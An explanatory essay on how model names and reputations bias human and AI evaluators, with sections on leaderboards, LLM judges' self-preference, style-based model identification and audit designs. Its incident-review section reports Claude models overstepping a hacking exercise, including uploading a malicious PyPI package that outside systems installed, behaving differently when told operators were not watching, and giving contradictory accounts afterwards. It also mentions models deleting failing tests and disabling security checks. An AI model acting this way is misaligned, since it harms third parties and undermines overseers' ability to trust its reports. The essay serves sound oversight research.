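Arena's official rankings come from blind votes, so a brand can influence them only if voters guess which model they are using. A leaderboard that showed names from the start would be easy to distort. If two models were equally good but a famous name raised one model's grades by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual convention, that model would win about 56% of the votes. This is a lead of about 39 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system that AI leaderboards have borrowed.

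A small bias matters most when competitors are close together. For papers that reviewers could look up, Zhao and colleagues found that one step up in the most prestigious author's institution raised a paper's chance of reaching a rating of 4.5, near the borderline for acceptance, by 2.5 percentage points. It raised the chance of reaching 2 by only 0.2 points, and of reaching 7 by 0.3 points. Part of this pattern must reflect better papers, since a similar peak appeared among papers that reviewers could not look up. But in any ranking, a small bias changes more outcomes when many entries are near a cut-off. A label could easily determine which of two good models a company buys, though it won't turn a terrible model into the leader.

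### Safety reviews

Safety reviewers have a difficult task even without a label to bias them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI that carries out programming tasks by itself. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The experiment did not vary what people believed about the agent, so it did not test the effect of labels, but it shows how easily expectations could affect reviewers' judgments. When the evidence of a flaw is faint, a reviewer who requires even slightly more evidence before reporting a problem can miss it.

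Excessive distrust is also easier for a company to discover than excessive trust. A distrustful reviewer raises false alarms, and colleagues who investigate them will soon complain. In the example with 1,000 answers, about 62% of that reviewer's reports would be wrong. The trusting reviewer's extra mistakes are faulty answers that passed, which nobody may look at again until something goes wrong. Companies are therefore more likely to correct excessive distrust than excessive trust, although this too is an inference from how the errors arise that researchers have not measured.

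Review records may not reveal the bias. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that if reviewers record only whether they accepted or rejected an AI's work, nobody can later tell whether they checked it carefully or rubber-stamped it. Such records also don't show whether the work was accepted because it was good or because reviewers trusted the model. Calculating the reviewers' sensitivity or criterion requires knowing which answers were flawed.

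Morabito and colleagues found that people copied more from a model they believed to be strong, which suggests that trust can change what users do as well as what they say. Trust in a model could plausibly also lead a reviewer to open fewer of its files. That reviewer could judge every file they read very well and still miss flaws in the ones they didn't open.

### Incident reviews

After an incident, reviewers have to decide what a model did and why, and they nearly always know which model it was. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organizations' real systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic initially viewed the incidents as closer to operational failures than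 to misconduct by the models, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment that also covered a fourth incident. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed. The company now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

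The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this about 1% of the time. It was also more likely to admit that it might be causing real harm when told that its operators would not read the answer (27% of the time, against 13%).

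Anthropic found no attempt to conceal actions in any of the four incidents. It also found no evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, but the model's answers to follow-up questions contradicted each other, and Anthropic saw some reason to doubt that they were entirely genuine. Contradictory answers could come from a confused system or an evasive one. A reviewer who thinks Claude is honest might settle on confusion sooner than a reviewer who expects it to scheme, even if both read the same transcript. Person-centered moral judgment should influence reviewers most in cases like this, where they know what the system did but not why.

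Nothing shows that such a bias affected Anthropic's conclusions. The second assessment was harsher on Claude than the first, which would be surprising if reviewers were determined to excuse it. Anthropic attributes the earlier mistake to a hurried preliminary analysis. The reviewers also ran tests that did not rely on Claude's own account, such as editing the transcript and checking whether the model's actions changed. They cited milder cases of recklessness in earlier models to argue that the incidents were not a new kind of failure. That was a fair use of the earlier models' record, because the reviewers were asking whether the behavior had appeared before.

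Anthropic has given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its staff and the transcripts for a separate investigation. METR has no product to defend, which removes one reason to favor Claude. But its investigators know which model they are studying, and they will have read what Anthropic said about it. People also can't read every transcript, so in its search for further incidents, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out and relied heavily on language models to classify the evidence.

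## Do AI graders avoid the bias?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues explain in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) that having people review thousands of medical answers from several models is too expensive and slow. Researchers therefore increasingly use AI graders instead, most often OpenAI's. Popov reports in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) that leading economics journals have started using an AI tool called Refine to check papers before publication.

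An AI grader could be swayed by a model's reputation even though it has no career to protect or colleagues to impress. It learned from text that people wrote, including their opinions of AI, and often from people's choices between answers, so it may have learned their prejudices too.

AI graders are at least easier to test for this bias than people are. People remember what they have read, so researchers usually have to show each label to a different group. A model can start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the same grader can score the same text under every label.

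### People and models on the same task

In *Label Effects*, Sun and colleagues paired a professional's answer to each of 150 health questions with one from GPT-4o. Forty people rated how much they trusted a dozen of these answers, and eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task. Half of the answers were labeled with the wrong source.

On a five-point scale, people's trust averaged 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label, a standardized difference of about 0.2. All eight models also gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The paper shows the models' ratings only in charts, so the size of their bias is hard to compare with people's.

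People and models also both preferred GPT-4o's answers. Among people, the gap was 3.85 to 3.62, nearly twice the label effect, although Sun and colleagues describe it as the smaller effect.

The researchers also tested a meaningless label, "[TAG]". The models' ratings under it were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label. This suggests that these models penalize the AI label more than they reward the human one.

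Eye tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when it said "human" and at the answer more often when the label said "AI". This fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that people spent less time on comments they thought were mainly human work. Sun and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in six open-weight models by measuring attention, the weight a model gives each part of the text as it produces a score. The label received more attention per word than the answer, especially when the label said "human". But the meaningless tag often received the most attention of all, so heavy attention to a label doesn't show that the label raised the score.

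Other comparisons disagree about whether people or models are more biased. In the literary experiment in *The human-authorship halo*, 556 people and 13 models both favored passages labelled as human-written, and the models did so more strongly. Nahar and colleagues found that with logical fallacies, labels affected people much more than models. The task may explain the difference, since judging literary style leaves a grader more room to follow the label than deciding whether a fallacy is present.

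### Do models prefer their own work?

An AI grader often scores answers that it wrote itself. If it rates them highly, it may be biased, its answers may be better, or it may favor its own writing style.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the effect of writing style by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences about events, characters, settings and style, and did this 30 times. Their choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

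Seven of the ten graders gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and each grader's severity, Chae and colleagues estimated an average self-preference of 0.18 points. The estimate fell to 0.003 when they left out two models that had given nearly every selection one of two neighboring scores.

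They conclude that the apparent self-preference came from these confounds. That is fair for the average, but the graders varied a good deal. When an analysis kept all ten graders and let each have its own degree of self-preference, the average was still 0.18, with an uncertainty range of −0.08 to 0.44. Some models may therefore favor their own selections while others mark theirs down.

When models grade prose, self-preference is much easier to find. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden. They compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not look biased just because its answers were better. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was almost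 three places for GPT-5.6 Sol but only a third of a place for the smallest model, Qwen3.8-27B.

The two results are compatible if models respond to their own way of writing, which Chae and colleagues had removed. A more worrying possibility is that a model with a false belief about a drug repeats the mistake in its answer and then marks the answer correct. Physicians' grades could help distinguish these explanations, but the physicians have not finished reviewing the answers.

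Not all models favor their own prose, either. Popov had current models write 90 short texts and grade them with no author named. On a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points higher, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower.

### "Your own selection"

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the graders who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. The label said either "your own selection" or "another language model" and never named a model. To keep quality equal, they matched each grader's own selections with other models' selections that it had scored about the same when grading blind. These are the average scores:

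| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label.

Both labels contributed to the gap. Compared with the earlier blind scores, "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.15 points on average across the ten graders, and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28. Six graders showed both effects, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under either label.

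Because the penalty is the larger part, this may not be mainly self-preference. Of the two labels, only "another language model" makes it explicit that a machine made the selection. Sun and colleagues found that an AI label alone lowers models' ratings, so some of the 0.43 points could be an ordinary AI penalty. A third label, such as "a human writer", would help separate that penalty from self-preference.

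Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A simple halo effect would have raised all three scores. The label may have made the proposals look bolder, though it is unclear why.

Product names have a weaker effect than the words "your own". When Ansari and colleagues showed the names on the medical answers, self-preference shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. In Popov's experiment, labelling a grader's own text with its family's name instead of a rival's added 0.16 points for Gemini 4 Argon but only about 0.02 for the other two. Perhaps a model doesn't reliably connect a product name with itself. If so, the risk of bias is greatest where the setup makes it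 clear that the text is the model's own, as when a model checks a draft it wrote earlier in the same conversation.

### Famous names

A model's name can still influence AI graders. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. The models then picked the best post on each topic when the posts had no model names, true names or false names. The researchers concluded that Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them.

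Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when they had no label, 11% when they were labeled as Gemini's and 51% when they were labeled as Claude's. Most of the change therefore seems to be a penalty for the name "Gemini". Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time under its own name, 54% under ChatGPT's and 18% under Gemini's, so it favored its own name only slightly over ChatGPT's.

Thirty posts on ten topics are a small basis for such large claims, and the paper gives no margins of error. All three names also changed places at once, so a post could gain because a rival post had received a worse name. Chae and colleagues point out that, with real names, nobody can tell a model's preference for itself from its opinion of a brand, and that the models may also have recognized their own writing.

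Popov's much larger experiment with newer models found smaller effects. He took four documents he had written, changed only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude", and collected 10,944 scores. Compared with no name or his own name, an AI's name in the filename changed the average score by −0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon.

Some individual documents showed larger effects than these averages. Sonnet scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but it scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher. The same pattern appeared in the 90 AI-written texts, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of the four-document sample. For Sonnet, more than 80% of the variation due to labels depended on the particular text, compared with somewhat over a third for the other two graders. Subtracting a fixed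 correction from Sonnet's scores would therefore remove very little of its bias.

A label can also change whether a grader accepts a piece of work. In a small test in 2026, three open-weight models reviewed 63 short pieces of Python code, each in a sound and a faulty version, and decided whether to accept the code or test it first. The only thing that varied between reviews of the same code was the name of the model said to have submitted it. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was more willing to accept code under the names of Anthropic's models than under those of its own family. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious when it saw any name, but the change was smallest for OpenAI's. When it saw the names of Google's Gemma models, it switched 34 of its 126 decisions from accepting the code to testing it.

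The three reviewers didn't rank the names in the same order, so they weren't simply repeating one reputation from the internet. The effect of a name also depended on the language of the instructions. The name Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen's probability of accepting the code by 19 percentage points with English instructions but by only 3 with Polish ones. The averages combine sound and faulty code, so they don't show whether a trusted name led reviewers to accept more faulty code.

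### A person from China

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale of the University of Zurich had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements rather than grade them. The statements covered subjects such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Each model rated every statement once with no source and once with each of nine sources, which gave 192,000 ratings in total.

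Attributing a statement to an unnamed language model changed average agreement by less than one percentage point in either direction. Attributing it to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest drop, at 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. It agreed 85% with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China".

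DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favor of universal healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suspect that the models were judging whether the opinion fitted the speaker's country. This would be a misreading of the task rather than prejudice against Chinese people, but it would distort the ratings just as badly. The label described a human author, so the result doesn't show how AI graders treat answers from Chinese models.

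### Do AI graders mention the label?

In these extreme cases, the models' explanations revealed the label's influence, but usually they don't. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between pairs of answers or stories and give a short reason. They swapped the labels and counted how often the models' choices followed the labels.

When one text was labelled as human-written and the other as AI-written, GPT-4o's choices moved towards the human label by 6 percentage points for factual answers and 16 for stories. The shift reached 45 points for Gemma 3 27B on stories. Authorship appeared in no more than 2% of the stated reasons for any of the six models. Dates had a larger effect. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories moved by 71 points towards the one supposedly written in 2025 rather than 1950, and the date never appeared in its stated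 reasons.

A reason that does mention the label isn't much more informative about whether the label affected the choice. When judging factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and dates in 57%. The dates affected its choices, but ethnicity hardly did.

The students who watched Nisbett and Wilson's Belgian lecturer were also unaware of what had influenced them, but they denied the influence when asked. Nobody asked these models about the labels, so they failed to mention the influence rather than denying it. The models also had to give their verdict before their reason, so the written reason could not have guided the choice. Newer models that reason at length before answering might mention labels more often, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

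### One grader in place of many

AI graders are biased too. Like people, they tend to rate a text higher when they read that a human wrote it. All three of Popov's graders did so even for AI-written texts, by 0.11 to 0.13 points out of 10. When the text is instead attributed to a particular AI model, the direction of the bias is much less predictable, so a company that changes its grader may also change which competitor benefits.

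An AI grader's errors are also less likely to cancel out than those of many people with different prejudices, because a single model applies the same tendencies to every answer it grades.

AI graders can also favor their own prose without seeing a name, so this bias doesn't depend on reputation. The models that Ansari and colleagues tested favored answers from their own family by 1.27 places, although this figure includes each model's own answers. A company that uses one of its models to grade the next could therefore overrate the new model even if the prompt doesn't identify its maker.

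## How can grading be protected from the bias?

Morabito and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on users' judgment to evaluate models should either hide the models' identities or measure what users expect of them. Graders who can't tell the models apart still have expectations, but they expect the same of every answer, so no model gains from its name.

### Blind grading on comparison sites

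On Arena, visitors learn the two models' names as soon as they vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site then draws new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, so knowing the last pair doesn't reveal the next one. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them side by side, but those votes don't count towards the public rankings.

Keeping graders blind is harder in the middle of an ordinary conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard inside a chat application where users know which model they are talking to. Occasionally the application shows two unnamed replies, one from that model and one from a rival. After the user picks one, it reveals both names, continues the chat from the chosen reply and encourages the user to switch to the winning model.

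Someone who has exchanged twenty messages with a model may recognize which of the two replies sounds like it. Later comparisons in the same chat have the same problem, because one of the two replies always comes from a model whose name the user knows. Scale AI's ranking formula corrects for which model was already in the conversation. This removes the average advantage of familiarity, but a famous model may gain more from being recognized than an obscure one does.

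Hiding the model's name also leaves in place every preference that comes from the reply itself. On Scale AI's leaderboard, a reply 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Scale AI adjusts its rankings for length, formatting and loading time.

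### What anonymity changed at 57 journals

The best field evidence on hiding names comes from scientific publishing. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, studied 156,015 submissions to 57 journals from the physics publisher IOP Publishing. From November 2020, 49 of these journals began encouraging authors to remove their names from manuscripts, but did not check whether they had. The journals changed their policies at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not.

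Authors anonymized only 22% of the papers they submitted under the new policy. Even so, positive reviews rose by 2.4 percentage points and acceptances by 5.6 points for authors with no citations. Both fell for authors with 1 to 100 citations, by 1.8 and 4.6 points. They also appeared to fall for more highly cited authors, by 1.0 and 2.2 points, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

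Editors could still see every author's name, and their decisions about which papers to send for review did not change significantly. This makes it more likely that the other changes came from hiding names from reviewers. But the researchers had no independent measure of the papers' quality, so the study shows who gained from the policy but not whether reviewers became more accurate.

These figures average over all authors, including the majority who left their names on their papers. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that anonymity itself raised an uncited author's chance of acceptance by 19 points. They assume that the policy had no other effect, such as making reviewers more suspicious of papers that still carried a name.

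Optional anonymity could also backfire if only obscure authors used it, because reviewers would learn to treat a missing name as a bad sign. That risk was limited here because 19% of the most cited authors' papers were anonymous. A company that grades AI answers can avoid the problem by hiding every model's name.

Enforcing anonymity at journals takes a lot of work. Where IOP required it, about half of the manuscripts still contained identifying details, and the publisher estimated that full enforcement would take editors an extra 1,878 hours a year. Software can easily remove the name above an AI answer, but graders may still recognize the model from the answer itself.

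### How graders recognize a model anyway

Sometimes a model names itself, which can give a grader a true or false belief about which model wrote the answer. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked several models which version of Claude they were. GPT-4o replied that it was ChatGPT, while Google's gemini-2.0-flash typically agreed that it was Claude. Software can search for such statements and drop the answers that contain them.

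Style is much harder to remove. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on thousands of answers from five chat models. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, reached 97.84% with five newer systems, using only the first 800 characters of each answer. Simple formatting statistics alone gave 95.79%.

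People are far worse than classifiers at telling which model wrote a text. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that the researchers who built the five-model classifier were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart themselves. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news written by language models from news written by people.

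Experience seems to make a large difference, though. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) had frequent users of language models judge whether people or AI had written 300 articles. The majority vote of five such users misclassified only one article. Identifying the specific model is harder, but professional graders who use several models every day can probably do it better than the public.

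A rough calculation shows how much bias could survive. Suppose a grader compares answers from two models and believes their own guess about the source as firmly as they would believe a label. If they guess correctly with probability p, then

remaining share of the label effect = 2p − 1

because the wrong guesses cancel some of the right ones. With p at 0.65, blind grading leaves 30% of the bias, so the 12-point label effect in the first section's example would shrink to 3.6 points. With p at 0.98, it leaves 96%. Most people are probably less sure of a guess than of a label, in which case less of the bias would remain.

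Some AI graders can often tell from the text alone which company's model wrote an answer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models a single text and asked which AI had written it, without listing options. For texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company 98% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 59% of the time. Even the best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, was right about 35% of the texts from eight other companies, and it almost never named the exact version of a 2026 model.

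The three best detectors consistently mistook Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, attributing at least 89% of its texts to Claude. An AI grader might therefore judge Kimi K3's answers by Claude's reputation even when both names are hidden. But Desai and colleagues asked the models to identify the source. A model that is scoring an answer may not consider who wrote it, so blind grading may fail less than these figures suggest.

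Developers can try to disguise the style of the answers. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that removes distinctive formatting and phrasing where possible and shuffles the order of the answers separately for each AI grader. Disguising the style probably helps less than it seems to. When Sun and colleagues told four open-weight models to write in plain text, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Its accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model reworded the answers.

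Plain text might hide which model wrote an answer from people better than from a trained classifier, since emojis and headings are the easiest clues to notice. But rewriting an answer may also correct an error, introduce one or remove the answer's warmth, so it suits grading accuracy better than grading tone.

A grader who talks to a model can also question it to work out which model it is. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified all ten models behind code names from their one-word answers after asking each more than 90 questions, and eight of them after asking 20. In a separate test, telling models to act as "Ava, a friendly assistant" reduced identification by only 9 to 16 percentage points. Ordinary voters won't ask that many questions, but someone who wants to push a particular model up a leaderboard might.

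### Swapped-label audits

A company that can't keep its graders blind can still measure how much the label changes their scores. In a swapped-label audit, graders score a sample of answers again, some with the true label, some with a false one and some with none. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) used a similar design, in which people rated texts with no labels, true labels and swapped labels. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a simpler version for AI graders, which score the same answers with and without the model's name. The difference between the two scores is the label effect.

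Human graders remember answers, so each label needs either new graders or answers that the same graders haven't seen. A safety team should also run the audit on copies of the answers, after making its real decision, so that a falsely reassuring label can't lead it to approve a dangerous answer.

The number of graders depends on the smallest effect the company wants to detect. If each person grades one answer, the number needed for each label is

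n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

In practice, each person usually grades many answers. That helps, but twenty grades from one person contain less information than one grade each from twenty people, because a harsh grader is harsh every time. If ρ is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between graders, and each person grades m answers under a single label, the total number of grades must rise by a factor of

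1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The last column of the table assumes that ρ is 0.3 and that each person grades 20 answers, which makes the factor 6.7.

| Effect size (d) | Example of an effect this size | People per label, one answer each | People per label, 20 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A small effect by convention | about 390 | about 131 |
| 0.26 | Human or AI label on relationship advice (Festor and colleagues) | 232 | 78 |
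| 0.43 | Oversold or undersold model, rated for usefulness before use (Morabito and colleagues) | 85 | 28 |

With ρ at 0.3, detecting the smallest effect requires at least about 118 people per label, no matter how many answers each person grades. An analyst who treated all the grades as independent would wrongly think that 20 people per label were enough.

A study needs far fewer graders if each one sees both labels, because comparing a grader's own scores under the two labels cancels out their general harshness. If the label affects everyone equally, a study with about 28 graders, each grading 20 answers with half under each label, could detect an effect of 0.2. However, seeing both labels may exaggerate the effect, as the large meta-analysis on responses to AI suggested, so this design is best when graders also see mixed labels in their normal work.

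An audit needs many different answers as well as enough people. Popov found that most of the label's influence on Claude Sonnet 5.5 varied from text to text, so an audit of 20 answers could miss a bias that appears in others. A better design gives each person a different batch from a pool of several hundred. The batches should also be short, since Loth and colleagues found that accuracy at judging news declined after about 30 evaluations, which they attribute to fatigue.

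If the audit finds no significant effect, the company can't conclude that its graders are unbiased. To have an 80% chance of ruling out any effect as large as 0.2 when the true effect is zero, it would need about 430 people per label, each grading one answer. Also, a grader who recognizes Claude's usual style under Gemini's name may not believe the label, in which case the audit will underestimate the effect of labels that people do believe.

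### Measuring what graders expect

A company can also record graders' expectations and allow for them in its analysis. Morabito and colleagues suggest giving graders a short questionnaire with each rating. For example, a grader could write down the score they expect from a model before reading its answer.

If many people grade the same answers, the analyst can estimate the expectation weight w from how much grades rise with expectations. In the first section's example, the grade rises by 12 points when the expectation rises by 40, so w is 0.3. The analyst can then use w and each grader's expectation to remove the expectation's share from each grade.

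In real data, people who expect high scores may simply be generous graders, which would make w look too large. Giving graders randomly chosen labels, as in an audit, would help separate generosity from the effect of expectations. The question might also make people think about a reputation they would otherwise ignore. Morabito and colleagues proposed the measurement but did not test whether such a correction produces more accurate grades.

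They also suggest identifying the parts of an evaluation where expectations can affect grades most. In their experiment, the descriptions had the largest effects in the most open-ended task, so a company with a limited budget might concentrate its safeguards on questions with no clear right answer.

### Separate ratings and known flaws

Asking about each quality separately can help graders notice when a charming answer is wrong. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, used this method to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5. In 850 conversations, 490 evaluators rated the two models, without seeing their names, on qualities such as truthfulness, tone and emotional intelligence, and gave written reasons for their ratings. They preferred GPT-4o slightly more often (48% against 43%) but reported excessive flattery in 9% of its replies and only 2% of GPT-5's, so their general preference did not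 decide every rating.

The comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o was blind, but evaluators who had seen the online complaints about GPT-5 could have guessed which model was which. People had been saying that it was colder than GPT-4o, which used emojis freely. Asking evaluators to write down their reasons offers little protection, because the students who watched Nisbett and Wilson's lecturer were sincere but mistaken when they explained their own judgments.

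Asking a grader about each quality separately doesn't prevent a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked irrelevant answers as less factual. A stronger method is to have one person check the facts and another rate the tone, so that neither person's impression can affect both ratings. Neither should know which model wrote the answer, because its reputation could still influence them both.

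The most direct way to check reviewers who report flaws is for the company to give them some answers whose flaws it already knows and some it knows to be sound. It can then calculate each reviewer's sensitivity and criterion, and vary the labels to see whether a trusted name changes either. In the first section's example, trust lowered the share of flawed answers a reviewer caught from 80% to 63%. Detecting a drop of that size would take about 110 independent judgments of flawed answers under each label, and more if each reviewer judges several.

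Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and reviewers may look harder if they know that some answers are tests. This makes the results better for comparing labels than for estimating how many real flaws reviewers miss.

### Grading before the name appears

Reviewers who eventually need to know which model wrote an answer can still grade it blind first. The software stores that grade, reveals the model's name and lets the reviewer add a second grade with a reason for any change. The company uses the first grade to measure the answer's quality and can consider the second when it decides what to do.

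The difference between the two grades also gives a running estimate of the label effect. It will probably be too low, because people don't like to contradict a judgment they have just made. None of the experiments described so far tested this procedure on AI answers, so the case for it rests on the evidence for blind grading.

The company has to make sure nobody can change the first grade after seeing the name. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* proposes a commit-reveal system built on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. In such a system, people commit to an entry before anyone reveals information that might tempt them to change it. Within a single company, a log that reviewers can't edit would do the same job.

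### How to use a model's history

A company can use a model's history to decide how many answers to check and what to check for, without telling reviewers which model wrote each one. This addresses the main objection to blind grading, which is that it withholds useful evidence. For example, a model that has deleted failing tests before may do it again, and a reviewer who doesn't know this may not look. The company could add "look for deleted tests" to the checklist for every answer in the batch.

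Suppose two models each produce 1,000 answers. The company checks a random 100 from the model with the good record and 400 from the one with the bad record, mixed together so that batch size doesn't reveal which model wrote them. Blind reviewers find 5 flawed answers from the first model and 60 from the second. The estimated flaw rates are 5% and 15%, so the second model's rate is three times as high. Its raw count is twelve times as high because more of its answers were checked, so the company must divide each count by the number of answers checked before adding the results to either model's record.

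Even a trusted model needs a minimum number of checks. If 10 of its 1,000 answers are dangerous, a random check of 100 will include none of them about 35% of the time. Checking 300 would reduce that risk to about 3%. The right minimum depends on how much harm a missed answer could do. A good record does little to justify going below that minimum when the model is new or has just changed.

A model's history matters more when reviewers have to explain an action as well as detect it. If a model has disabled a security check, its past behavior may help investigators decide whether this was a mistake or part of a pattern. A reviewer who doesn't know which model it was can first establish from the transcript what it did and how serious that was. Investigators can then consult its record to assess the likely cause and decide whether to restrict the model.
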